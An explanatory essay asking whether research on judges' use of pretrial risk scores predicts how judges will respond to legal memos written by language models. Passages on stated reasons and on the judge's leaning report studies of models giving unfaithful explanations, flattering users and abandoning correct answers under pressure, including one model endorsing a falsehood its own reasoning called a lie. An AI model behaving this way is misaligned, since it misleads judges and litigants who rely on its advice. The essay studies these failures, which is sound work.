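# Does evidence about risk scores show how judges respond to legal reasoning written by language models?

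## Risk scores and written analysis as advice to a judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a number or category computed from a few recorded facts to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. More recently, some judges have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which give written advice.

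Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date from last year. In one courthouse, the judge gets a single sheet that rates his risk of missing court as 4 and his risk of a new arrest as 5, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and lists the release conditions that county policy attaches to those scores. In another courthouse, the judge gets a two-page memo written by a language model. It sets out the bail statute, reviews his record, cites two appellate rulings, answers the objection a prosecutor would probably raise, and concludes that the judge should release him under supervision. The judge could paste the memo's last three paragraphs into the order.

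The memo is an example of written analysis, which is prose from a language model that gives a judge reasons for a legal conclusion, as a memo, an answer or a draft ruling. Economists, psychologists and criminologists have spent years studying how judges use risk scores. The evidence on written analysis is newer and there is less of it, which may lead people to assume that judges treat both kinds of advice the same way. The problem of transfer is whether a finding about judges who receive risk scores also holds for judges who receive written analysis.

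### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its formula is public. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp created it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, and finished it in 2013. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), they started with 1.5 million pretrial records from nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about 750,000 of them, all for defendants whom a court had released. They kept nine of the hundreds of factors they considered. These cover the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the arrest, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The tool doesn't use interviews with defendants because they added nothing to the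 predictions.

Each factor carries points. The weights apparently come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that models the odds of an outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that a defendant fails, for example by missing court, and each x records one factor. Raising e to the power b gives that factor's odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when the factor is present. Lowenkamp told the Stanford team that the developers based the points on these odds ratios and rounded them to make scoring easier. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes the weights in the same way. The total is a rough index because the PSA adds its points, while odds ratios have to be multiplied. To attach a probability to each total, the developers counted how many people at that level had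 failed.

The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) are enough to score the man in the example. For missing court, he gets 1 point for his pending charge, 1 for his prior conviction and 2 for his recent missed date. Those 4 points convert to a 4 on the six-step scale. For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert to a 5. He is not flagged for violent arrest because he has 2 points and the flag requires 4. In the developers' data, 31% of people who scored 4 for missing court missed it, and 48% of people who scored 5 for a new arrest had one. If he were 23, he would lose the 2 points for age and his new arrest score would drop to 4, where the rate was 30%.

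Any instruction about release comes from a Release Conditions Matrix, not from the scores themselves. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each local system must write its own matrix to match scores with conditions of release. The official *PSA Scoring App* applies the matrix and prepares the report for the court. The step from "about half of such people had a new arrest" to "release him with weekly check-ins" is therefore a local policy choice, and two counties can attach different conditions to the same score of 5. The judge can at least see what went into the scores, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires every report to list the results for all nine factors beside the three scores. It also forbids scoring by hand.

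Researchers usually measure how well such tools predict with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen defendant who failed above a randomly chosen one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, and called their accuracy acceptable. The AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks such a pair of defendants in the wrong order about three times in ten.

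### How a language model produces a memo

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), rather than giving it a list of nine factors to score. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that earn high ratings. When a judge or clerk types a request for a memo and attaches the case file, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, well over a thousand times for two pages. Many current models first generate a stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before the text that the judge reads. Because picking a token usually involves some chance, the same input can yield different responses, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A points table gives the same result each time.

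A language model that relies on its training alone may cite a ruling that does not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of statutes and rulings for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomized trial, with Pakistani trial judges, of JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses this method on Pakistani law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower tool, the Default Assistant, designed with court attorneys and judges. It compares a case with a fixed list of legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotations from the original filings. Sources make a memo easier to check, but the search can still miss the controlling case, and the model can misdescribe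 the case it was given.

Judges already receive advice of this kind. In September 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss, of the British Court of Appeal, publicly described using generative AI to help draft judicial opinions (Avery 2026, *NYU Law Review Online*). Some scholars and judges would go much further, letting models settle what a contract or statute means, or even decide whole cases and write the supporting opinions. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) describe these proposals in *Generative Misinterpretation* and argue that the models are not yet fit for judicial chambers.

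### Stated reasons and actual causes

The PSA's calculation is also its explanation. Anyone with the points table can redo the sum and see that the man's age raised his score from 4 to 5. But a language model generates the reasons in a memo the same way it generates the conclusion, and those reasons can read well without describing what determined the conclusion.

The computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it looks reasonable to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that, in law, an unfaithful explanation can look principled while concealing a biased or arbitrary pattern.

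Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for this gap by changing the law and keeping the facts the same. They gave seven openly downloadable models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether there was a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life. Then they asked the same about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The models usually named the right article, but their verdicts changed in only 31% to 59% of cases. An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may breach both articles or neither. A test on nondisclosure agreements gives better evidence, because Sadhu and colleagues could identify twelve cases in which swapping one contractual obligation for another changed the right answer. The verdict changed in 50% to 67% of these cases, so in at least a third of them the models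 kept a verdict that should have changed. Some of that is surely ordinary error, because the models got only 58% to 77% of the original contract questions right. The models were also small and each test had only thirty cases, so the exact rates should not be assumed to hold for the systems a court would buy today.

Results for stronger models are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They showed a second model one question together with the first model's answer, and had it predict how the first model would answer a slightly different question. The second model did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

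gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so a model's stated reasons do carry information about what it will do. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The questions came from health, business and ethics, so it is still unknown whether legal explanations do better or worse.

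The soundness of a legal argument does not depend on what produced it, so a judge can check a model's argument against the statute. The judge is on weaker ground when using the model's stated reasons to infer how it would have treated other facts. If the memo emphasizes the man's stable address, the judge may infer that the model would have made a different recommendation for a homeless defendant, and that may be false. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the law professor Eric Posner raised the same doubt about models' reasons in an April 2026 lecture. He also described a gap between how human judges publicly justify their decisions and how they actually make them, so human reasons are not a perfectly candid standard for comparison.

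### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Y is what later happens, such as whether the defendant misses court, and X is the set of recorded facts. The tool predicts Y from X. The judge also uses X, but the judge's prediction depends as well on facts missing from the record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and on noise such as fatigue.

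- How well does the tool predict? This compares the tool's prediction with Y, and the AUC belongs here.
- Does the tool beat judges? This compares the tool's prediction with the judge's own.
- What do judges do with its advice? This compares the decisions of judges who have the tool with the decisions of judges who do not.

Whether a risk score predicts well, whether it outperforms judges, and whether it changes their decisions are separate questions. A score can predict well but do no better than judges, and even one that would outperform them has no effect if they ignore it. In practice, the effects of risk scores on judges' decisions have been modest at most.

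Transfer concerns only the third question, which rules out a popular kind of experiment in which a model decides a case alone. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. The model followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. In a later test on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, unlike human judges. But no judge in either experiment read a model's output before ruling, so the results don't show how a judge would respond to a memo from such a model, even a very good one.

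Written analysis also lacks a convenient outcome to check it against. Court records show whether a released defendant came to court, but no later event shows whether a ruling on the lawfulness of a search was legally correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as a reason for concentrating on risk scores. To find out whether a memo led a judge into error, researchers have to establish the right answer some other way, for example by using a question on which the law is clear.

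### Terms for what a judge does with advice

Five terms cover most of what researchers measure. The definitions of agreement and error recovery follow *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used them for logic puzzles and Law School Admission Test questions.

| Term | Meaning | Example in court |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | How often a person's final answer follows the advice, right or wrong | A judge adopts the memo's conclusion in 80 of 100 motions |
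| Overreliance | Following advice that is wrong | A memo rests on a repealed statute, and the judge rules accordingly |
| Agreement rate | The share of cases with correct advice in which the person gives the advised answer | Of 80 correct memos, the judge follows 76 |
| Error recovery | The share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still reaches the correct answer | Of 20 wrong memos, the judge still rules correctly in 16 |
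| Override | A judge's decision that departs from the recommendation attached to a risk score | The matrix points to supervised release, and the judge sets cash bail |

Two judges can have the same reliance but differ in how often they are right. The judge in the table follows 76 correct memos and 4 wrong ones, or 80 out of 100. A second judge might also follow 80, but with 64 correct and 16 wrong. If each motion can only be granted or denied, the first judge is right 92 times and the second 68 times. The second judge follows four memos in five whether they are right or wrong, which is visible only when agreement and error recovery are measured separately.

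When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, a judge can reject bad advice and still decide wrongly. A judge who rejects a memo's wrong sentencing range and then picks another wrong range has avoided overreliance but has not recovered from the error. Counting overrides also doesn't show whether they were mistakes or improvements.

A high agreement rate doesn't prove that the advice influenced judges. A judge who would have released the defendant anyway will also agree with a memo that recommends release. To measure what the advice changed, researchers need either the judge's answer from before the advice arrived or a comparable group of judges who never received it.

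## What must be alike for findings about scores to apply to written analysis

Suppose a careful study finds that judges in one county released the same share of defendants after they began to receive risk scores. A neighboring court plans to give its judges a language model and wants to know whether to expect the same lack of effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), who study this kind of inference in *External Validity*, call a causal effect transportable when there is a "license to transfer" it from an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe.

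Their opening example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If age affects how people respond to the treatment, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, there is an easy correction:

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in that group in Los Angeles × that group's share of New York)

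Suppose the treatment cures 10% of people under 50 and 30% of everyone older. If half of Los Angeles is under 50, the cure rate in the trial will be 20%. If a quarter of New York is under 50, the predicted cure rate there is 25%.

The correction depends on an assumption about causes. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age, which nobody has measured, with language skill, which is related to age but has no effect on the treatment. The Los Angeles result carries over unchanged if New Yorkers have the same ages and learn languages younger, but it may not if their skills differ because their ages differ. The data on skill can look identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might work differently in the new place. They assume that the unmarked mechanisms work the same way in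 both places, so the old study is no help if every mechanism is marked.

In the court example, the judges may be much the same people, but the treatment differs. Pearl and Bareinboim mention work by Hernán and VanderWeele on predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another, which they regard as a special case of their theory. Scores and memos are two versions of advice to a judge, and the route from advice to ruling could differ in at least five ways: how much of the decision the advice covers, how well anyone knows its accuracy, whether the advice depends on the judge's own leaning, whether anyone can see when the judge departs from it, and who writes the reasons. No existing table of effects allows a correction for these differences in the way that the age groups allowed one for New York.

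### How much of the decision the advice covers

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

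Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but restricted how judges may use risk scores. The purposes of sentencing are deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, and a forecast of new crimes is relevant to only some of them. Trial judges therefore may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor.

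So a judge can fully believe a score and still not follow it. She may agree that a shoplifter will probably be arrested again but think that shoplifting doesn't justify jail. A memo on the whole motion already accounts for such considerations, so a judge who departs from it must think its conclusion is wrong, or at least that another is better. This is a reason to expect judges to follow memos more often than scores. If they do, the modest effects of scores would be a poor guide to the effects of memos.

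However, a longer argument also gives a judge more points to disagree with. A judge might accept the memo's reading of the bail statute but reject its assessment of the defendant's record. How much of the decision a tool covers also depends at least as much on the particular tool as on whether it produces numbers or prose. A release matrix turns a score into a recommendation about most of the bail decision, while the Default Assistant only compares a filing with a list of legal requirements.

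### How well anyone knows that the advice is right

People disagreed about whether COMPAS was accurate, but its accuracy could be measured. The Loomis opinion cites a 2007 review for California's prison department, which found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. It also cites a 2010 study for the same department, in which the general recidivism scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin hadn't completed its own study, but it could have done so by following released offenders and counting new offenses.

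The accuracy of legal advice is harder to establish, partly because the law keeps changing. A legal answer can be right in one jurisdiction and wrong in another, or right until a court overrules the case it relies on. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) contrast law with medicine, where facts about the body stay mostly stable. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union acts repeal, extend or correct one another, and then altered the source documents, for example by changing the date on which a rule took effect. Their instructions let the models disregard material that looked misleading, but the models tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models did so more. A memo's accuracy therefore depends on what the search software retrieves that day, and a test result from one collection of documents may not hold for another.

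On hard questions there may be no agreed answer to test against. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and summarized the facts and the best arguments for each side. They put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 still named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Developers have since replaced these models, and the rates today may be much lower. The answers would still be hard to grade, because competent judges had disagreed in every case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, also work with split decisions. They measure how far a model's verdict depends on the quality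 of the advocate arguing each side, and don't try to mark answers as right or wrong.

Most motions are presumably easier to decide than a divided appeal. The question of whether a filing missed its deadline, for example, usually has one right answer, and a court could test a model on a few hundred such questions before buying it. A judge could then know how accurate the model's memos are on these questions about as well as they could know the accuracy of a risk score. That would not be true where the law is unsettled, which is also where a judge might most want help.

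### Whether the advice depends on the judge's own leaning

A judge who wants to detain the shoplifter and a judge who wants to release him get the same PSA score, because the nine facts determine it. If they describe the case to a chatbot in their own words, they may get different memos.

One cause is sensitivity to wording. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) wrote *Prompting from the bench* in response to opinions in which a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, had asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of phrases such as "physically restrained". They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by ending with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Such small changes could reverse a model's conclusion. Fourteen of the models were openly downloadable and the other was GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens with current commercial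 systems.

The other cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe, at the expense of accuracy. Short tests vary in whether they detect it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reports that 22 of 24 results on one set of simple sycophancy questions were zero, which it attributes to the test having become too easy. In a second short test in the same paper, which used only ten prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user in 80% of its answers to open-ended questions under ordinary step-by-step prompting, compared with 30% for human respondents.

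Models also give in more often as a conversation goes on. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a confident but mistaken user who raised a new objection at every turn, for up to 25 turns. The questions rested on 100 false assumptions, such as that stoplights detect cars by their weight. Four current commercial models endorsed the false assumption in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25. In a few of these conversations, the model had never given the right answer. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at the twelfth turn, although it had described agreement as a lie in its own reasoning. Few judges will argue with a model for 25 turns, but a judge could easily do so for five.

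Legal work rarely involves a flat factual error of this kind. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, describes an error that is harder to notice, in which models start from the client's account of the facts and then use real legal knowledge to support it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) studies models that select or omit legally relevant information to suit the role named in the prompt. A judge who types "draft an order denying bail" has named a conclusion as well as a role. Outside law, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of personal disputes with their replies to a user who had an opinion. The replies shifted toward agreeing with the user or taking no position.

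Chatbots may not entrench what a judge already thinks, even if they favor arguments that support it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats entrenchment as a sampling problem, in which the evidence that reaches users is skewed toward their existing beliefs. But the largest experiment on actual choices found the opposite effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers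 asked for predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot raised points that people had missed. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy slightly. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to be more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, but choices were still no more extreme than without a chat. The experiment didn't involve judges or law, and a judge who has read both sides' briefs has probably missed fewer points than someone seeing an economics puzzle for the first time. But it does show that biased advice doesn't necessarily lead to more biased decisions.

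Even so, a judge learns less when a memo confirms an impression she typed into the prompt than when a score confirms her impression that a defendant is risky, because the score was calculated without her view. Courts can prevent much of this problem by having a clerk submit the case file with a fixed prompt that gives no hint of the judge's view. A judge can also ask for the best memo on each side, which she can't do with a score. However, not every score is as independent as the PSA. COMPAS draws partly on an interview, and the 2007 California review found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person consistently.

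### Whether anyone can see a departure

When a county matrix recommends supervised release and the judge sets cash bail, the case file records both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers, chief judges and newspapers can count such overrides. According to the Loomis opinion, Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that staff would disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, and the developer's guide encouraged them to override it when their professional judgment called for it.

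A memo may leave no such record, because a judge can read it on her own screen, use one paragraph and close the window. It is also unclear what counts as a departure if she keeps the conclusion but replaces the reasons, or keeps the reasons but changes the bail amount. Visibility may also affect the ruling itself. A judge who releases someone against a "high risk" recommendation can expect criticism if he commits a crime, but she can reject a memo without anyone knowing. That should make memos easier to reject. It could also make them easier to follow, because nobody will ask her to justify following a memo that nobody else has seen.

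If courts kept the model's drafts, researchers could compare each draft with the final ruling and see which sentences the judge kept. They would learn much more from this than from an override of a risk score. Without the drafts, a low number of visible departures from the written analysis is little evidence that judges followed it.

### Who writes the reasons

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written reasons as a safeguard. A trial judge who uses a COMPAS score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that judges should also discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may lawfully consider a score but may not rely on it. The judge who sentenced Loomis had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the justices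 pointed to the other reasons he had given.

Requiring judges to write out their reasons works as a safeguard for risk scores because a score contains no reasons. The judge has to produce them, and while writing she may find that they don't support the decision she was about to make. A language model's memo can supply as many reasons as she likes. If she pastes them into the order, an appeals court will see a full explanation but can't tell whether anyone thought it through. The requirement could therefore fail completely for memos even if every judge complies with it.

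This difference is smallest in courts that give only brief oral reasons for bail decisions. It is also smaller where law clerks write the first drafts, because judges there are used to editing someone else's reasoning. For those judges, experience with clerks may be a better guide to the effect of a language model than any study of scores.

### Secret formulas and checkable arguments

The differences so far mostly suggest that memos will influence judges more than scores do. Whether memos will also mislead judges more depends on how easily a judge can catch an error, and errors are easier to catch in prose than in a score.

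Loomis's central complaint was that he couldn't examine the calculation. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret, and a defense expert testified that the trial judge didn't know which population the tool had compared Loomis with. The justices replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the report, and could argue that the resulting scores were wrong. They also ordered that future reports include warnings to judges about the secrecy, the lack of a Wisconsin study and the evidence of racial disparities. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, although Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get." At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

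Publishing the formula, as the PSA's developers did, answers the complaint about secrecy but gives a judge little to dispute. She can see that a pending charge adds three points to the shoplifter's score for a new arrest, but not whether those points are misleading in his case, because they summarize what happened to a very large number of other people. But if a memo says that an appellate ruling requires release, she can read the ruling. If she checks, she can also discover that a cited case doesn't exist, a statute has been repealed or the record has been misquoted.

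Checking the reasoning does not reveal every error. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had named opposite winners on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, because the answers just weighed the competing arguments differently. A judge who received only one answer from such a pair could check every step and never learn that another run might have favored the other party. Loomis's complaint about COMPAS also applies to language models, since a commercial model's internal calculation is at least as hidden.

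### How accuracy depends on agreement and recovery

So a memo could make judges better at using correct advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. To see the net effect, let a be the share of advice that is correct. The judge rules correctly either by agreeing with correct advice or by recovering from wrong advice, so

accuracy = a × agreement rate + (1 − a) × error recovery

In an invented example, a judge must grant or deny each of 100 motions, and the advice she receives is correct for 80 of them, whether it comes as a score or a memo. She agrees with correct advice 70% of the time when it is a score and 90% of the time when it is a memo. She rejects wrong advice 60% of the time when it is a score and 30% of the time when it is a memo. Experiments on written explanations have measured actual rates.

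| Outcome in 100 motions | Score | Memo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, judge follows it and is right | 56 | 72 |
| Correct advice, judge rejects it and is wrong | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong advice, judge rejects it and is right | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, judge follows it and is wrong | 8 | 14 |
| Total correct rulings | 68 | 78 |

Over the same 100 motions, the memo raises accuracy from 68% to 78%, but wrong rulings that follow wrong advice rise from 8 to 14. A court that looks only at total accuracy will approve of the memo, even though a litigant who lost because of an invented precedent will object to it.

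Which format produces more accurate rulings depends on how often the advice is correct. Compared with the score, the memo produces 0.20 more correct rulings for each correct piece of advice and 0.30 fewer for each wrong one. If a is the share of advice that is correct, these effects cancel when 0.20 × a = 0.30 × (1 − a), or a = 0.6, and both formats produce 66% accuracy. Below that, the memo does worse. At a = 0.5, it produces 60% accuracy, against 65% for the score.

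If 80 pieces of advice were correct, a judge who followed all the advice would be right 80 times, more often than in either column of the table. But she could justify that policy only if she knew the advice was 80% accurate, and perhaps nobody knows that when the law is unsettled. She would also no longer be exercising her own judgment. Suttle and Lillis argue that legal systems appoint people whose own judgment they trust, and expect them to respond to the arguments in their decisions rather than simply pass them on.

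*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways a person can fail to make the best use of advice. In cases where her own first answer differs from the advice, she may follow the advice too often or too rarely overall, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Publishing a tool's accuracy may help someone who makes the first mistake because she misjudges how good the tool is. Someone who can't tell good memos from bad ones may instead need a better display of the evidence or a stronger reason to study it.

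The break-even point of 0.6 depends on the agreement and recovery rates staying constant as a changes, and they may not. If judges notice that memos are usually right, they may check fewer of them, so agreement would rise and recovery would fall. Better models may also stop making obvious mistakes, such as inventing cases, but still make subtle ones. If a memo is wrong because it repeats the judge's own mistaken leaning, she is the person least likely to catch the error. If correct advice rises from 80 to 90 of every 100 motions while recovery drops from 30% to 10%, wrong advice halves from 20 motions to 10, but the wrong rulings that follow it fall only from 14 to 9. Recovery could also improve if better models point out the weaknesses in their own arguments and judges read the warnings.

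## What judges did when courts gave them risk scores

Researchers have studied how judges used risk scores in many thousands of cases. Judges changed some decisions when courts gave them scores, but they also often overrode the recommendations. Only some of their reasons for overriding would apply equally to a memo written by a language model, so whether these findings extend to such memos depends partly on those reasons.

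### Matching a recommendation without seeing it

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial in which the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail in about half of the cases. The researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, so they could also measure how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge hadn't seen it. The analysis uses interim data from 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

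| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge granted it | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge set it | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge granted a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

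Showing judges the PSA raised the share of decisions that matched its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, a net change of about one decision in 18. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in the trial's counts, 70% is the share of decisions that matched when judges did not see the recommendation.

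When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of all cases with or without seeing the recommendation.

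To find out whether the decisions got better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A judge can grant a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new offense, or can set cash bail for someone who would have done neither. Nobody can observe the second kind in a single case, because the person never got the signature bond. But random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would fail on a signature bond, and this is enough to calculate the difference between the groups:

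change in unnecessary cash bail = change in all cash bail + change in failures on signature bonds

Suppose the judge sets cash bail in 25 of every 100 cases with or without the PSA, but two fewer people fail on signature bonds when the judge has the PSA. The judge must have moved two people who would have failed on signature bonds into the cash bail group, and moved out two who would not have failed.

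In the actual trial, neither kind of error changed significantly for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The estimates were fairly precise, and the results were similar for men and women and for white and nonwhite arrestees. The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found for deciding when to show the judge the PSA would have lowered the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

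The PSA was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases while the judge set it in 25%. Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for nonwhite arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older open language model, and asked it for a decision followed by an explanation. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, who never read its explanations.

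The trial covers one county, and the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. A judge who sees the PSA in every second case may learn which factors it weights most and apply them in the other cases, so the trial may understate the PSA's effect. The trial is still the strongest evidence available that a risk score can change some of a judge's decisions without making them noticeably more or less accurate.

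### Recommendations that lost influence

Virginia's use of a risk score provides evidence about long-term, statewide effects, which a trial with one judge can't. The state added the score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended that defendants with low scores receive a sentence other than jail or prison, but judges could decide otherwise.

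*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the risk-score cutoff for recommended diversion with defendants just above it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation clearly influenced judges, although they diverted fewer than half of the defendants the guidelines recommended diverting.

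Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for defendants whom the policy didn't cover. They found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. If the score had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, this shift should have reduced crime. They found no robust evidence that it did, and the version published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

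Judges' leniency toward young defendants explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but judges have traditionally seen it as a reason for a lighter sentence. After Virginia adopted the score, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Younger defendants' sentences lengthened by 12% relative to those of older defendants, and would have lengthened by 53% with full compliance.

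Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the 2024 version also links departures from the recommendations to marital status, employment and race. Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations alone would predict. The 2019 version found no statewide increase in racial disparity, but found one in the courts that seemed to respond most to the score. Judges there were more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

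The score's influence in Virginia seemed to decline over time, and Stevenson and Doleac think this suggests that judges did not find it useful. There was a similar decline in Kentucky, where a law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk level when setting bail. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found in a separate study that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

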